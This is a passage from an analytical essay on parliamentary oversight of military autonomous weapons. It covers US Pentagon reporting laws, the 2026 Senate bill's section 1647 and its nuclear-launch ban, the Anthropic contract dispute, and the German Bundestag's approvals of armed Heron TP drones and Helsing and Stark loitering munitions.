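Congress might hear nothing if the programme's managers decided that the drone was still semi-autonomous, because it would then get no senior review, no waiver and no entry on a list. They could argue that the marked area contained one known rocket battery, and that the software was only finding members of a group the operator had already selected. Or they could install the new mode and instruct operators not to use it. The exemption depends on whether a weapon has a mode in which it is "intended" to function autonomously, and they could say that this one has none.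 Such readings could be honest, since the directive does not settle hard cases such as the tank formation that scatters before a swarm arrives.

The directive has internal safeguards against this. Testers must check software changes made after the initial operational testing for new "operating states", meaning new ways the system can behave. Combatant commanders, the officers in charge of US operations in a region or field, must make sure nobody uses or modifies an exempt weapon outside its exemption without approval. But if a commander broke that rule, none of the three laws would require the Pentagon to report it.

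The Pentagon could also rewrite the directive so that the updated drone no longer needed a review, much as it widened an exemption in 2023. Section 251 would then require a briefing within 30 days, but the briefing would cover the general rule, and this drone might not come up. The drone and others like it would no longer need a senior approval or a waiver, so they would drop out of the other two reports as well. The Pentagon can therefore shrink those two reports by changing its own policy.

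Congress could fix much of this without defining autonomy. It could require the Pentagon to send the committees its documents on exempt weapons and to report any later software change that affects how a weapon selects targets. The committees would then learn about disputed cases as well as weapons the Pentagon agrees are autonomous.

### Who can make sense of a report

Members of Congress can see classified material by virtue of their office, but their aides need security clearances. A senator who reads in a classified annex that the Pentagon has approved a drone may have nobody to discuss it with, because few personal offices are likely to employ someone who has the clearance and understands targeting software. The committees' own staff are better placed, but they also have to deal with the rest of the defence budget.

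Reporting laws also depend on members of Congress wanting the information. Basumallik and colleagues give the example of a Pentagon steering committee on advanced AI, which Congress ordered in the 2026 defence act. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, wrote to Hegseth in March to ask for a staff briefing on the plans. By the end of June, there was still no public information showing whether the committee existed. Basumallik and colleagues think that sustained interest from even one or a few members could keep such a body on the department's agenda.

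The Congressional Research Service gives members of Congress nonpartisan analysis that helps them interpret what the Pentagon tells them. Its *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explained that the directive requires a person to assess the situation and decide to deploy the weapon, "which can then operate autonomously". Two months later, in June 2026, a defence official told NOTUS that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities", which the directive does not require. The paper also set out what Congress could do next, such as writing the directive's requirements into law, demanding more notices or restricting money. But the service's analysts do not inspect weapons or audit the Pentagon's files.

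GAO audits files, so it could compare the yearly lists with the documents on exempt weapons and the records of software changes to find a drone that should have gone to review. But audits take time. GAO's work on the Pentagon's testing office ran from January to June 2026. GAO also cannot force the Pentagon to act. In December 2025 it made 13 recommendations about the department's testing policies. By August 2026 the department and the armed services had addressed none of them, according to a letter from members of both armed services committees, published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026).

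Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to study science and technology on its behalf. In 1988 the office warned that the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's planned missile shield, had a significant chance of failing catastrophically the first time it was used in a real war, partly because nobody could test its software under realistic conditions. Congress stopped funding the office in 1995, when a new Republican majority was cutting spending. GAO has since expanded its own technology assessments, but it does them alongside its audits of the rest of the government. If the office had survived, it could have told Congress which questions to ask about autonomous weapons before the Pentagon wrote its rules for them.

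### The testing office

Much of the evidence on whether a weapon works has to come from the Pentagon's operational test office. Congress created the office in 1983 after scandals over poorly tested weapons, including the M16 rifle, which malfunctioned in Vietnam, and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun. Its director reports to both Congress and the secretary of defense. In the software example, its testers would be most likely to notice that an update had given the drone a new way of choosing targets.

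In his May 2025 order, Hegseth called some of the office's functions "redundant, nonessential, non-statutory". He concluded that the office slowed the delivery of good weapons to the troops, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*. He estimated in his memorandum that the order would save more than $300 million a year.

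The office lost most of its civilian posts and its contract support from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that manages the Pentagon's raw test data. Staff told GAO that they then had no access to the central data for about two months. The order also restricted their use of the secure rooms where they work on classified programmes. By the end of July 2026, the office's unclassified annual reports were no longer on its website, although the law requires an unclassified version for Congress. The letter published by Senator Warren's office uses these facts to attack Hegseth, but most of them come from GAO's audit.

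GAO suggested that Congress consider whether the law should explicitly require the office to oversee classified and fast-track programmes. Oversight of fast-track programmes matters for autonomy because a cheap drone with frequent software updates is more likely to come through one of these than a traditional programme that takes many years.

The Pentagon's latest budget request would cut its testing office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association. Congress had already ordered the defence secretary, in the 2026 defence act, to request enough money for the office to do its job. The Senate Armed Services Committee's 2026 bill would also make the office responsible for checking that autonomous weapons work as expected against an enemy who adapts. The appropriations committees do not have to accept the lower figure. If they do, and the bill becomes law, Congress will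 share the blame for giving the office more to check with far less money.

### Reporting as a substitute for deciding

Sceptics can reasonably say that the three laws let members of Congress claim to have acted on autonomous weapons while every decision stays with the Pentagon. Requiring reports suits legislators who would rather avoid the subject, because it offends neither voters who want humans to decide nor manufacturers who want fewer conditions. The laws notify Congress of decisions only after they are made, unless a yearly report happens to cover a review still in progress. They also set no penalty for a late or empty report.

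Congress has been stricter about arms sales. Under the Arms Export Control Act, the president must normally notify it of a major sale 15 or 30 days before going ahead, depending on the buyer, so that members can try to stop it. The president can veto their resolution, as Trump did in 2019 over sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. But an objection before a sale may still change the outcome, which is hardly true of an objection to a drone that units are already using.

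Congress needs information about autonomous weapons before it can restrict them. If it refused money for any that had skipped the senior review, for example, it would need to know which ones had. Basumallik and colleagues see the three laws as an example of Congress building on its earlier requirements, which first covered changes to the policy and later covered particular weapons and waivers. They suggest that Congress could next write all or part of the directive into law. The pace of technological change is another argument for gathering information before setting detailed rules. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator from South Dakota, told NOTUS that a policy on this technology can be out of date within six months. At that pace, a yearly list is also too slow.

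Congress needs information to write restrictions, but this does not show that information leads to restrictions. Members proposed firmer rules in 2026, after the three reporting laws had passed, but the Arms Control Association attributes those bills to unease about the administration's changes to AI policy and does not mention anything members learned from the reports. Since no report is public, outsiders cannot judge whether the reports influenced the bills.

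The case for reporting would be stronger if Congress required notice before fielding and published the unclassified lists. Congress could also penalize the Pentagon for failing to report. In the same act that created the waiver notices, it withheld part of Hegseth's travel budget until the Pentagon handed over unedited video of its strikes on suspected drug boats, but it attached no such condition to the reports on autonomous weapons.

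## The attempt in 2026 to write human judgment into US law

The three reporting laws left the Pentagon in control of the rules on autonomy. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill that would write many of those rules into law. The push for this grew out of a dispute over contract terms.

### "Any lawful use"

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Hegseth issued an AI strategy that required the department to put "any lawful use" language in its AI contracts. A supplier that accepts this language can't forbid any legal military use of its product. Anthropic, whose models the Pentagon was already using, wanted two exceptions, for fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that current models were too unreliable to choose targets without a person, but did not reject autonomous weapons in principle. The Pentagon answered that it did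 not want to use the models for either purpose, but that a contractor should not decide what the armed forces may do.

Talks broke down at the end of February. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might let an adversary spy on or sabotage military systems. The formal designation followed in March, and Anthropic challenged it in court.

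The Pentagon argued reasonably that elected government, not a company, should set the limits. A company's terms cover only its own product, and the department can buy from a less scrupulous competitor. But "lawful" was a weak limit in this case, because no US statute restricts how much autonomy a weapon may have. Beyond the law of war, which applies to every weapon, there was Directive 3000.09, which the department wrote and can rewrite. The Pentagon's argument was less convincing because Congress had not decided how much autonomy to allow.

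### The bills

Several members of Congress then tried to write human judgment into law. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand of New York introduced a bill on 2 June. On 5 June Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days. Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, and Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee that writes the defence budget, introduced a bill on 8 June. Adam Schiff and Elissa Slotkin had their own proposals, and Mark Kelly had one with Representative Suhas Subramanyam. A bipartisan House bill followed in July. Trump's order came too late to have prompted Gillibrand's bill, and three days is very little time to draft a bill as long as Reed and Coons's, so the order probably added urgency to work already under way.

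The senators differed most over what to ban. Slotkin's bill took up Anthropic's two exceptions: it would have barred the Pentagon from killing with autonomous weapons unless a human authorised it, and from using AI for mass surveillance of Americans. It would also have banned using AI to launch nuclear weapons. Gillibrand also wanted to keep AI out of nuclear targeting. Coons and Reed preferred a system of reviews, tests and records, with a few prohibitions. According to the Arms Control Association, their text was less specific than the other Democratic proposals about protecting Americans from surveillance.

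The committee's Republican majority accepted most of the Coons-Reed text and large parts of the Kelly-Subramanyam bill into the yearly defence bill. Kelly's contribution includes the phrase quoted in the headline of *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026). The milder version's success is unsurprising, since a flat ban on machines killing without authorisation would have stopped weapons the Pentagon already wants to buy.

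Gillibrand, Kelly, Reed and Slotkin all sit on the committee, and their seats let them attach their ideas to a bill that Congress passes every year. Kelly flew combat missions for the Navy, and Slotkin worked for the CIA and the Pentagon, so they have their own reasons to care about the subject.

The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* records that the full committee considered the bill in closed session on 9 and 10 June and approved it by 18 votes to 9. The vote was on the whole defence bill, so it doesn't show who supported the autonomy rules.

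### What section 1647 would require

The main rules are in section 1647 of *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), the committee's version of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2027. A separate section, 1653, deals with human oversight of the use of force. Section 1647 opens with a policy that the department should "maximize uses of autonomy and artificial intelligence capabilities to the extent practicable", with appropriate human oversight.

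The bill then sets out five general duties. People must exercise appropriate levels of human judgment and "consistently monitor" autonomous weapons that use AI. The department must try to make the systems accurate, ensure that its staff understand them, test them throughout their lives, and keep a way to switch off any that behave in unintended or illegal ways. These duties closely follow the ethical principles for AI that the Pentagon adopted in 2020, except that the bill replaces steps to minimise unintended bias with steps to ensure accuracy.

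The directive never defined "appropriate levels of human judgment". The committee tried to, but the two levels it created are based on the danger a weapon would pose if it failed, and neither determines how much a person must do before the weapon fires. A weapon is at Level 1 if its failure would pose little or no risk to human life or safety, and at Level 2 if the risk would be moderate or high. A Level 2 weapon must meet every testing requirement in the section, whereas a Level 1 weapon must meet only the relevant ones.

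The next duties are more substantial. Operators should be able to supervise a weapon during its mission, intervene or stop it at every stage, and take manual control when an enemy jams or deceives it. But the first line of the list qualifies every duty with "to the maximum extent practicable", and these three apply only "when appropriate given system design". A manufacturer that builds a drone without a radio link could argue that its design exempts it from the duty to let operators stop the drone in flight, even though such a rule is meant to influence the design.

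The record-keeping duty is firmer because it has no exception for design, though it is subject to the general qualification about practicability. Weapons should record their target selection data, their decision logic and their operators' actions in enough detail for someone to check afterwards whether an attack complied with the rules. After a strike on the wrong vehicle, investigators could see whether the operator or the software had chosen it, which outsiders could not establish about the drones in Libya.

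The department must also train operators to identify targets manually, in case the automated system fails, and give them a way to report doubts about a weapon without fear of reprisal.

### Who approves a weapon

The Arms Control Association describes the section as codifying the existing review. The section does keep most of the review's questions, such as whether a weapon will finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, but it changes who answers them.

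| | Directive 3000.09 | Section 1647 |
|---|---|---|
| Approval, before development and again before fielding | Three senior officials each time | The under secretary for research or someone the defence secretary designates, in consultation with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs |
| How long approval lasts | Until the weapon or its use changes too much | Three years |
| Waiver | Deputy secretary, for urgent military need | None, but a broad proviso for crisis and war |
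| Targeting software that is not itself a weapon | Not covered | Covered if it supports lethal targeting |
| Who can change the rules | The Pentagon | Congress |

Section 1647 would be weaker in one respect than the policy it was meant to secure. The under secretary for policy would lose the power to approve weapons, the vice chairman would only advise, and the secretary could designate anyone as the reviewer. A secretary in a hurry could therefore pick someone who agreed.

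The three-year limit, by contrast, would eventually require a new review of any weapon that had passed or escaped review under the directive, unless one of the section's own exceptions applied. But a "substantially similar variant" of an approved weapon also counts as approved, and the section doesn't define the term. A drone with new software looks the same as the old drone, so this clause might exempt the kind of change that most needs a review.

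The exceptions cover ten categories, most of them uncontroversial, such as unguided munitions, mines and unarmed vehicles. Supervised weapons that intercept sudden attacks are also exempt, as long as they fire only at objects. The directive limits this exemption to the local defence of places such as bases and ships. The Senate text omits that limit, so an interceptor operating far from anything it protects might qualify.

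A sentence in the definitions is more important. It provides that a weapon is not autonomous solely because it uses autonomous guidance in its final phase to find and follow "a target class" that an operator designated before launch. Under the directive, the drone whose software update lets it search a marked area for mobile rocket launchers is an autonomous weapon. Under section 1647, its manufacturer could argue that the drone needs no review because a person designated rocket launchers as a target class.

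The committee's lawyers could reply that searching several square kilometres is more than final guidance. One of the ten exceptions supports this reading, because it exempts final guidance only when a person has picked an individual target and the weapon does not have to distinguish between possible targets. But the definition and the exception set different limits, and the exceptions matter only for weapons that meet the definition. The text shows other signs of haste. One clause refers to exemptions in subsection (c), although they are in subsection (d). The text also covers software that helps to validate a target, but exempts systems that "are not weapon systems", which could describe the same software.

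### Waivers, incidents and enforcement

Section 1647 gives no official the power to waive a review, but officials may not need a waiver. Under the section's closing provisions, nothing in it prevents the "rapid development and deployment" of military AI in a national security crisis, a conflict or a war. An official relying on that language would not have to sign a waiver or explain the decision, and the existing duty to notify Congress of waivers under the directive would probably not apply. The armed forces most want to skip a review in wartime, when an untested weapon is also most likely to kill the wrong people.

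The same provisions describe the whole section as "temporary in nature", lasting until the technology matures enough to need less direct oversight. They set no expiry date and don't specify who would judge that it has matured.

The Pentagon's testing office would have to check covered weapons however they were bought, including through the fast-track programmes it mostly does not oversee now. Testers would look for unanticipated behaviour and for new operating states after a software change, and would check that a trained operator can readily understand the controls.

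The section would also create a central store of incident reports modelled on aviation safety, where airlines learn a great deal from crews' reports of near misses. The Pentagon would have to record cases in which a system selected a target against its commander's intent, even if nobody fired. These records could become the best evidence anywhere on how often autonomous weapons make mistakes, but Congress would not automatically see them. The section requires a yearly report to the defence committees until 2037, but only on "the administration of this section", and it does not specify what the report must contain.

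The committee was stricter in other parts of its bill. Section 1244 would withhold a quarter of the travel money of the defence secretary's office until the Pentagon delivered overdue plans and reports, including one on Taiwan's defence. Section 1634 would give the secretary seven days to tell the armed services committees about certain security incidents at AI contractors. Section 1647 relies on the department to check its own compliance. It would withhold no money and set no such deadline for telling Congress that an autonomous weapon has attacked the wrong people.

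The section also prohibits AI decisions to launch a nuclear weapon, certain surveillance in the United States, and lethal force by an autonomous weapon without appropriate levels of human judgment. The surveillance ban covers only what the Constitution does not permit, and it also exempts anything done in accordance with the law. A Pentagon that insisted on any lawful use of AI could accept that ban without changing much. The surveillance ban may not even apply to anything, because another subsection limits the section's requirements to lethal autonomous weapons and AI used in lethal targeting.

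### The ban on AI launching nuclear weapons

The nuclear prohibition has the longest history of the three. In its 2022 review of nuclear policy, the Biden administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. An administration can drop such a promise whenever it wants, so in April 2023 three Democrats, Senator Ed Markey and Representatives Ted Lieu and Don Beyer, and one Republican, Representative Ken Buck, proposed a law. Their bill, which Congress never passed, would have denied federal money for any launch by an autonomous system that was not subject to meaningful human control.

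Congress adopted a softer version in December 2024. The defence act for fiscal 2025 stated as national policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's decision requires positive human action. This statement guides the department but does not forbid anything. In November 2024 President Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, had agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but that agreement was not binding either.

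The Senate committee's wording of 2026 goes further than either, because it states that the defence secretary "may not use" AI for the decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. This ban is easy to support because no American programme depends on giving AI that decision and no company would lose a sale. The wording allows for exceptions in "another statute", but a later Congress could permit this use of AI even without that clause.

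The ban covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, which is the least likely way for AI to contribute to a nuclear war. A president might have a few minutes to respond to a reported missile attack. If AI has assessed the radar data, estimated where the missiles will land and listed targets for retaliation, the president still decides, but on information that nobody has had time to check. Gillibrand's proposal on nuclear targeting would have addressed part of this problem, but the committee left it out. Banning AI from early warning as well would be harder to justify, because better analysis of sensor data could also reveal a false alarm.

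### Does "human judgment" constrain anything?

It is hard to name a weapon that the standard of appropriate human judgment would forbid. A commander might study an area, decide that only the enemy has a certain kind of truck there, and launch a drone to hunt for those trucks over ten square kilometres for an hour. The US government has long considered that kind of human judgment sufficient. If the drone instead searched a hundred square kilometres for a full day, it would be much harder to believe that the commander's judgment covered every truck, but the standard has no numerical limit on area or time beyond which that judgment stops being appropriate.

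In practice, the standard works by requiring reviewers to ask whether a commander will understand the weapon. The answer may lead engineers to change a screen or add an abort button. The standard may also discourage proposals that an officer would be embarrassed to defend. Outsiders cannot see these effects because nobody publishes the reviews.

Even with the same vague words, a statute would prevent the defence secretary from dropping the standard and would make any use that breached it unlawful. An AI company bound to support any lawful use could then refuse a particular use by citing an act of Congress instead of its own terms of service. That would have given Anthropic a better argument, though perhaps not a winning one, since the Pentagon would say that its commanders always exercise appropriate judgment.

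A proposed alternative is a minimum decision time, which would give a person at least five seconds to consider a target before the weapon fires. This is much easier to enforce because an investigator can read the time from a log without settling what "appropriate" means. It would also limit one operator to 12 approvals a minute, which matters if software produces targets faster than anyone can think about them.

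Five seconds may be too short to make much difference. In 2024 Israeli intelligence officers told the journalist Yuval Abraham that they had spent about 20 seconds on each target suggested by an AI system in Gaza, mostly to check that the target was male. Critics did not regard this as meaningful control. A minimum time guarantees an operator the opportunity to decide, but the operator may still wait out the five seconds, learn nothing and defer to the machine.

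The military objection is that five seconds can be too long. A missile flying at 700 metres a second covers 3.5 kilometres in that time, and a ship's last defensive gun may have to stop it within a shorter distance. So a rule on decision time needs an exception for defence against missiles. A second objection is harder to meet with an exception. When the enemy jams the radio link, the operator of an attack drone cannot make a decision. Requiring five seconds for each target would therefore rule out any drone that picks its target after losing contact, and armies want autonomous drones mainly because they can do this.

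For those who think a legislature should settle the matter, a minimum decision time has the merit of forcing members to decide whether a drone may choose its own target when nobody can communicate with it. The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" lets them vote for human control without deciding this.

Some of the military's objections apply to the looser standard too. The Pentagon can revise a directive in months, while a statute stays in force until Congress acts. Reviews and repeat reviews take time, and Russian and Ukrainian drone makers change their software constantly. A commander may reasonably fear losing people to an enemy that doesn't have to conduct such reviews. The committee addressed this concern with many qualifications and the proviso for war, but these took away much of the section's force. A narrower rule with fewer exceptions, perhaps limited to weapons that attack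 people or occupied vehicles, might have constrained more while delaying fewer programmes.

### Congress also wants more autonomy

The policy of maximising autonomy follows earlier efforts by Congress to promote unmanned systems. In the defence act for fiscal 2001, passed in 2000, Congress set a goal of making a third of the military's deep-strike aircraft unmanned by 2010, and a third of its ground combat vehicles by 2015. John Warner, the Republican who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, pressed for these targets partly because they would keep American crews out of danger. The Army fell far short of the ground vehicle target. In 2006 Congress told the Pentagon to prefer unmanned systems in new programmes, and to certify that an unmanned system could not meet the need before developing one with a crew.

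Both laws were about removing the crew, and a remote pilot can still make every decision. But a force with more unmanned vehicles needs more pilots and more radio links, which an enemy can jam. Once Congress has paid for the vehicles, letting software take over more of the work starts to look like a practical solution to these problems. Members who voted for the goals of 2000 probably did not think they were voting on whether machines should choose targets.

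Section 917 of the 2026 U.S. Senate bill would establish a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command. According to the Arms Control Association, the command would train forces, write doctrine and have a role in operations. With its own budget and officers, it would give autonomous weapons a permanent advocate inside the military, but it might also develop enough expertise to identify bad ones. The House Armed Services Committee's public summary of the bill, *FY27 NDAA*, promises to speed up autonomous systems and mentions no limits on them.

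Congress can promote autonomy and regulate it at the same time, as it has long done with aircraft, but promotion gets more political support. New drones bring contracts, often to a member's own state, and could mean fewer soldiers killed. A review process can prevent accidents, but senators get little credit for accidents that don't happen.

### The December compromise

The bill moved slowly after June. On 24 June the Senate majority leader took the first steps to bring the committee's bill to the floor, and on 22 July the House passed its own. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) described a year of public disagreements between Congress and the Pentagon. In October the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, was still urging members to include robust limits in the final text, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026).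 Its appeal suggests that supporters were not confident the Senate provisions would survive.

Roger Wicker, the Republican chairman of the Senate committee, and Reed published the negotiated text on 8 December. Their announcement, from the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026), describes it as the product of the bill passed by the House and the bill reported by the Senate committee. The autonomy rules did not come from the full Senate at any stage. The text was still a bill that both chambers had to pass and the president had to sign. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that both chambers had released versions that day.

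In the House, the text took the form of a new bill by Alabama Republican Mike Rogers. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) contains several measures that favour autonomy. Section 226 sets operational autonomy requirements for unmanned surface vessels. Other sections cover standards for networked autonomous weapons against small drones, test corridors for small unmanned aircraft, and a plan for autonomous capabilities in reconnaissance units. These measures do not settle how much a weapon may decide for itself, because a ship that can sail for weeks without a crew doesn't have to choose its own targets.

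The Senate committee's announcement doesn't list individual provisions, so it remains unconfirmed whether the compromise keeps section 1647, its nuclear prohibition or the robotics command. For now, they are best understood as one committee's proposals.

Even if the rules on autonomous weapons are in the final text, few members will have had a meaningful vote on them. The compromise authorises $1.141 trillion and, according to The Defense Post's *Final $1.14 Trillion US Defense Bill Leaves Out Iran War Limits* (2026), raises military pay by 5 to 6 percent. It also contains laws on the State Department, the intelligence agencies, water projects and forests. A member who wanted stricter rules on autonomous weapons, or none, would have to vote against all of that to register the objection. The defence bill can therefore carry rules that could not pass alone, and the few negotiators who decide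 what stays in it have more power over military autonomy than either chamber.

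## Germany's parliament: armed drones from 2014 to 2022 and attack drones in 2026

A member of the budget committee of Germany's Bundestag can vote against a single weapon, unlike an American senator faced with a whole defence bill. The Bundestag must also consent before German forces go on an armed mission abroad, and few legislatures have both powers. German politicians argued for eight years about whether to put missiles on a drone flown by pilots. In February 2026 the budget committee approved thousands of attack drones that use AI to find targets, about four months after German military trials.

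### From the ministry to the committee

The 25-million-euro rule covers every defence contract above that value. The armed forces' procurement office negotiates the contract with the manufacturer, and the defence ministry sends it to the finance ministry, which submits it to the budget committee. The committee can approve, refuse or postpone the contract, or attach binding conditions. The procurement office can sign only after the committee agrees.

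The Bundestag's *Tagesordnung 30. Sitzung* (2026), the committee's agenda for 25 February, names a rapporteur from each of the five parliamentary groups for every arms contract, so the opposition also follows each purchase. The secretariat sent out the 25-item agenda six days before the meeting. Members had to judge two attack drones that afternoon and also deal with the office files of former chancellor Gerhard Schröder, a credit guarantee for a French energy supplier and heating subsidies for care homes.

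Großwald's *Germany's Defence Procurement* (2026), a running record of German arms purchases, counts 103 submissions to the budget committee in 2025, worth more than 83.5 billion euros, and 68 decisions in 2026 by early November. In April 2026 the committee held up an order for tank containers because the unit price had risen by 105 percent. In July it approved four frigates only on condition that the ministry reported every quarter and kept to a date for the first delivery. The Left party's parliamentary group complained in a September press release, Die Linke im Bundestag's *Keine Militärausgaben in Milliardenhöhe im Blanko-Check-Verfahren*, that the other parties approve the submissions without scrutiny, which seems too harsh where money is concerned.

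Because the rule depends on a contract's price, the ministry could buy a cheap software update without asking the committee, even if the update lets a drone pick its own targets.

The Bundestag's other power is over armed missions abroad. Since a Constitutional Court ruling in 1994, the government has needed the Bundestag's consent for them, normally in advance. The government writes the mandate, which sets out the task, the area and the forces' capabilities, and the Bundestag can accept or reject it but cannot amend it. Stationing troops in an allied country in peacetime does not count as such a mission, so the German brigade in Lithuania, the first unit due to receive the new attack drones, did not need a mandate to go there.

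### Eight years over missiles for the Heron TP

In 2014 the Bundestag's defence committee held a public hearing on the law and ethics of armed drones. American drone strikes in Afghanistan, Pakistan and Yemen strongly influenced the German debate. Critics called the strikes executions without trial and pointed to the many civilians they had killed.

In 2018 the governing coalition of Christian Democrats (CDU/CSU) and Social Democrats (SPD) agreed on a compromise: Germany would obtain five Heron TPs, large Israeli reconnaissance drones that can carry missiles, but without the missiles. The coalition agreement promised that the Bundestag would decide on weapons only after a detailed legal, constitutional and ethical assessment. The budget committee reinforced this with a binding resolution that the Bundestag would have to lift before the drones could carry weapons, a condition that held for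 almost four years.

The defence ministry (BMVg) held the promised debate in 2020 as a series of events with livestreams, online chats and sign-language interpreters. There was no audience in the room because of the pandemic. Most participants favoured armed drones. The ministry summarised the arguments that July in its *Bericht des Bundesministeriums der Verteidigung an den Deutschen Bundestag zur Debatte* (2020).

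The ministry mainly argued that armed drones would protect German soldiers. On 31 August 2019, the crew of an unarmed drone watched Taliban fighters set up rockets near the German camp in Kunduz, Afghanistan. The fighters launched eight, and four landed inside the camp. Nobody was hurt because the crew had given a warning, but they could not attack the launchers. Critics replied that hostile action had not killed any German soldier since 2014, so the need was less urgent than the ministry suggested.

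The report also described an attack step by step. A drone's crew reports a hostile act to a command post, where officers see the same video. A commander advised by a lawyer decides whether to approve a strike, but if civilian deaths are more likely, a more senior officer must make the decision. Representatives of the countries taking part can veto the strike. The crew then attacks the assigned target and can still abort. No comparable public account exists for the drones that the committee approved in 2026.

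In 2020, critics asked whether armed drones were a step towards machines that decide to kill. The ministry answered that people would always make that decision, and that the government rejected lethal autonomous weapons and wanted an international ban on them. But it described these weapons as entirely outside human control. Hardly any weapon fits that description, because a crew at least decides where and when to launch it. The ministry's promise was convincing for a drone with a pilot, but it did not settle how much the pilot could leave to software.

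By December 2020 the ministry had a contract for the missiles ready and expected approval before Christmas. The SPD had signalled that it would agree, but then refused. DW's *No armed drones for the German army* (2020) quotes the party's leader, Norbert Walter-Borjans, who saw an "extremely thin" line between "defending the lives of our soldiers and killing with a joystick". He also thought the Bundestag had not debated the subject enough. Tobias Lindner of the Greens, whose party opposed armed drones, disagreed and told the SPD to pick a side. The SPD was divided. Eva Högl, an SPD politician and the parliament's commissioner for the armed forces, thought the drones would make soldiers safer if the Bundestag controlled the rules for using them.

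The budget committee never voted on the contract because the finance minister, Olaf Scholz of the SPD, did not forward the defence ministry's application to it. A government normally has a majority in the committee, so the committee's power to refuse matters most when a coalition party is willing to use it. In 2020 the SPD had enough seats to block the purchase, faced an election in nine months, and had many members who disliked the idea of armed drones. The committee's power to refuse would have been of little use to the Greens and the Left, who opposed the missiles more consistently but were not in government.

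A similar compromise followed in April 2021, when the budget committee approved Germany's share in developing the Eurodrone, a larger drone that Germany is building with France, Italy and Spain. The SPD agreed on the understanding that Germany would first receive the aircraft unarmed and that arming it would need a separate decision.

Scholz became chancellor in December 2021, in a coalition with the Greens and the liberal Free Democrats. In their coalition agreement, three months before Russia invaded Ukraine, the parties promised to allow armed drones under binding conditions. In April 2022, after the invasion, the budget and defence committees approved 140 missiles for 152 million euros, 60 of them for training. The war probably made the decision easier and quicker, but the SPD and the Greens had changed their position before it began.

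The two committees required a separate Bundestag resolution before the drones could carry out attacks in any mission area. Crews had to work from the area of operations, and the committees ruled out targeted killings. The committees obtained substantial rules on who could order a strike and against whom, although the ministry had drafted many of them. The ministry kept the type of missile secret. The missile's operators can reportedly call off an attack until shortly before impact.

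The subject has attracted much less attention since. On 4 November 2026 the budget committee approved additional weapons for the Heron TP, which according to Großwald cost more than 250 million euros. CPM Defence Network's *Haushaltsausschuss bewilligt 6 weitere Beschaffungsvorhaben* (2026) reports that the approval was not public at first. The ministry said the purchase was needed to deter attacks on NATO. In 2020 the drone expert Anja Dahlmann had told DW that an enemy with strong air defences would quickly shoot down such slow drones.

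### The vote of 25 February 2026

The first contracts for loitering munitions went to two young German companies, Helsing and Stark Defence. DroneXL (2026), a drone news site, reported that all 17 test flights of Helsing's HX-2 in the October 2025 trials had succeeded. Stark's Virtus, a larger drone, missed its target on all four attempts during trials with British and German forces. The committee nevertheless approved about 268 million euros for each company. Großwald's *Bundestag Approves Helsing HX-2 and Stark Defence Virtus Loitering Munition Procurement* lists 4,300 HX-2s and 2,200 Virtus drones, but AFP's *German MPs approve military drones deal with start-ups Stark, Helsing* (2026) described the number as unspecified.

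The ministry had planned contracts that could have grown to 1.46 billion euros for Helsing and 2.86 billion for Stark. The committee capped each contract at 1 billion and required a new vote for any purchases above that, as Table.Media's *Bundestag's Budget Committee approves combat drone procurement and sets contract limits* (2026) reported. Members argued in their proposal that the ministry could otherwise tie up billions of euros for years without asking them, according to DroneXL.

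The committee also ordered the ministry to report on the purchases. According to Defense News, members wanted these reports because soldiers would start training with the drones before testing was finished. This saves time but makes it more likely that the armed forces end up with a weapon that does not work. The government can cancel a contract if the drone fails its qualification tests. Andreas Schwarz, who handles the defence budget for the SPD, said that buying in stages from three manufacturers would let lawmakers direct money to the best products.

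Accounts differ on purchases below the ceiling. Großwald reports that the ministry needs new approval for each order, while DroneXL and Table.Media mention a new vote only above 1 billion euros. If the second account is right, the ministry could spend over 700 million euros more with each company before the committee had to vote again.

Every condition reported in the press concerns money, quantities, progress reports or technical readiness. The agenda lists both contracts as "series procurement" of medium-range loitering munitions and does not mention how the drones choose targets. One of the two submissions is marked as restricted, and no text of the committee's resolution appears to be public. The unpublished papers could mention human control, but no party announced a limit on autonomy, and a party that had won one would have had good reason to announce it.

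Much of the public argument was about Peter Thiel, an American investor and supporter of President Trump who owns part of Stark. Sebastian Schäfer, the Greens' defence budget specialist, demanded to know how large the stake was and suggested that Stark find another investor. The ministry told members in a confidential report that Thiel had a passive minority stake. Stark gave a written assurance that satisfied both Schwarz and Boris Pistorius, the SPD defence minister. The Greens did not block the contracts.

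Rheinmetall, Germany's largest arms manufacturer, missed the first round because it had no working demonstrator ready for the trials. At the end of March the ministry asked the committee to approve its loitering munition too, for about 300 million euros at first and up to 2.4 billion in total. Citing Der Spiegel, Tassev (2026) wrote in *Frische Milliarden für Rheinmetall* that a week before members were due to vote, they had not yet been told prices or quantities. Pistorius had also skipped the usual development and testing cycles because of time pressure. The committee approved the contract in April, and Großwald records a first order of 300 million euros within a limit of 1 billion, the same limit as for the other two companies. Again, nobody reported a condition on autonomy.

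### Who selects the target

According to Defense News, loitering munitions of this kind use AI to analyse sensor data and propose targets to a human operator, who must approve an attack. If the German drones always work this way, they are semi-autonomous weapons.

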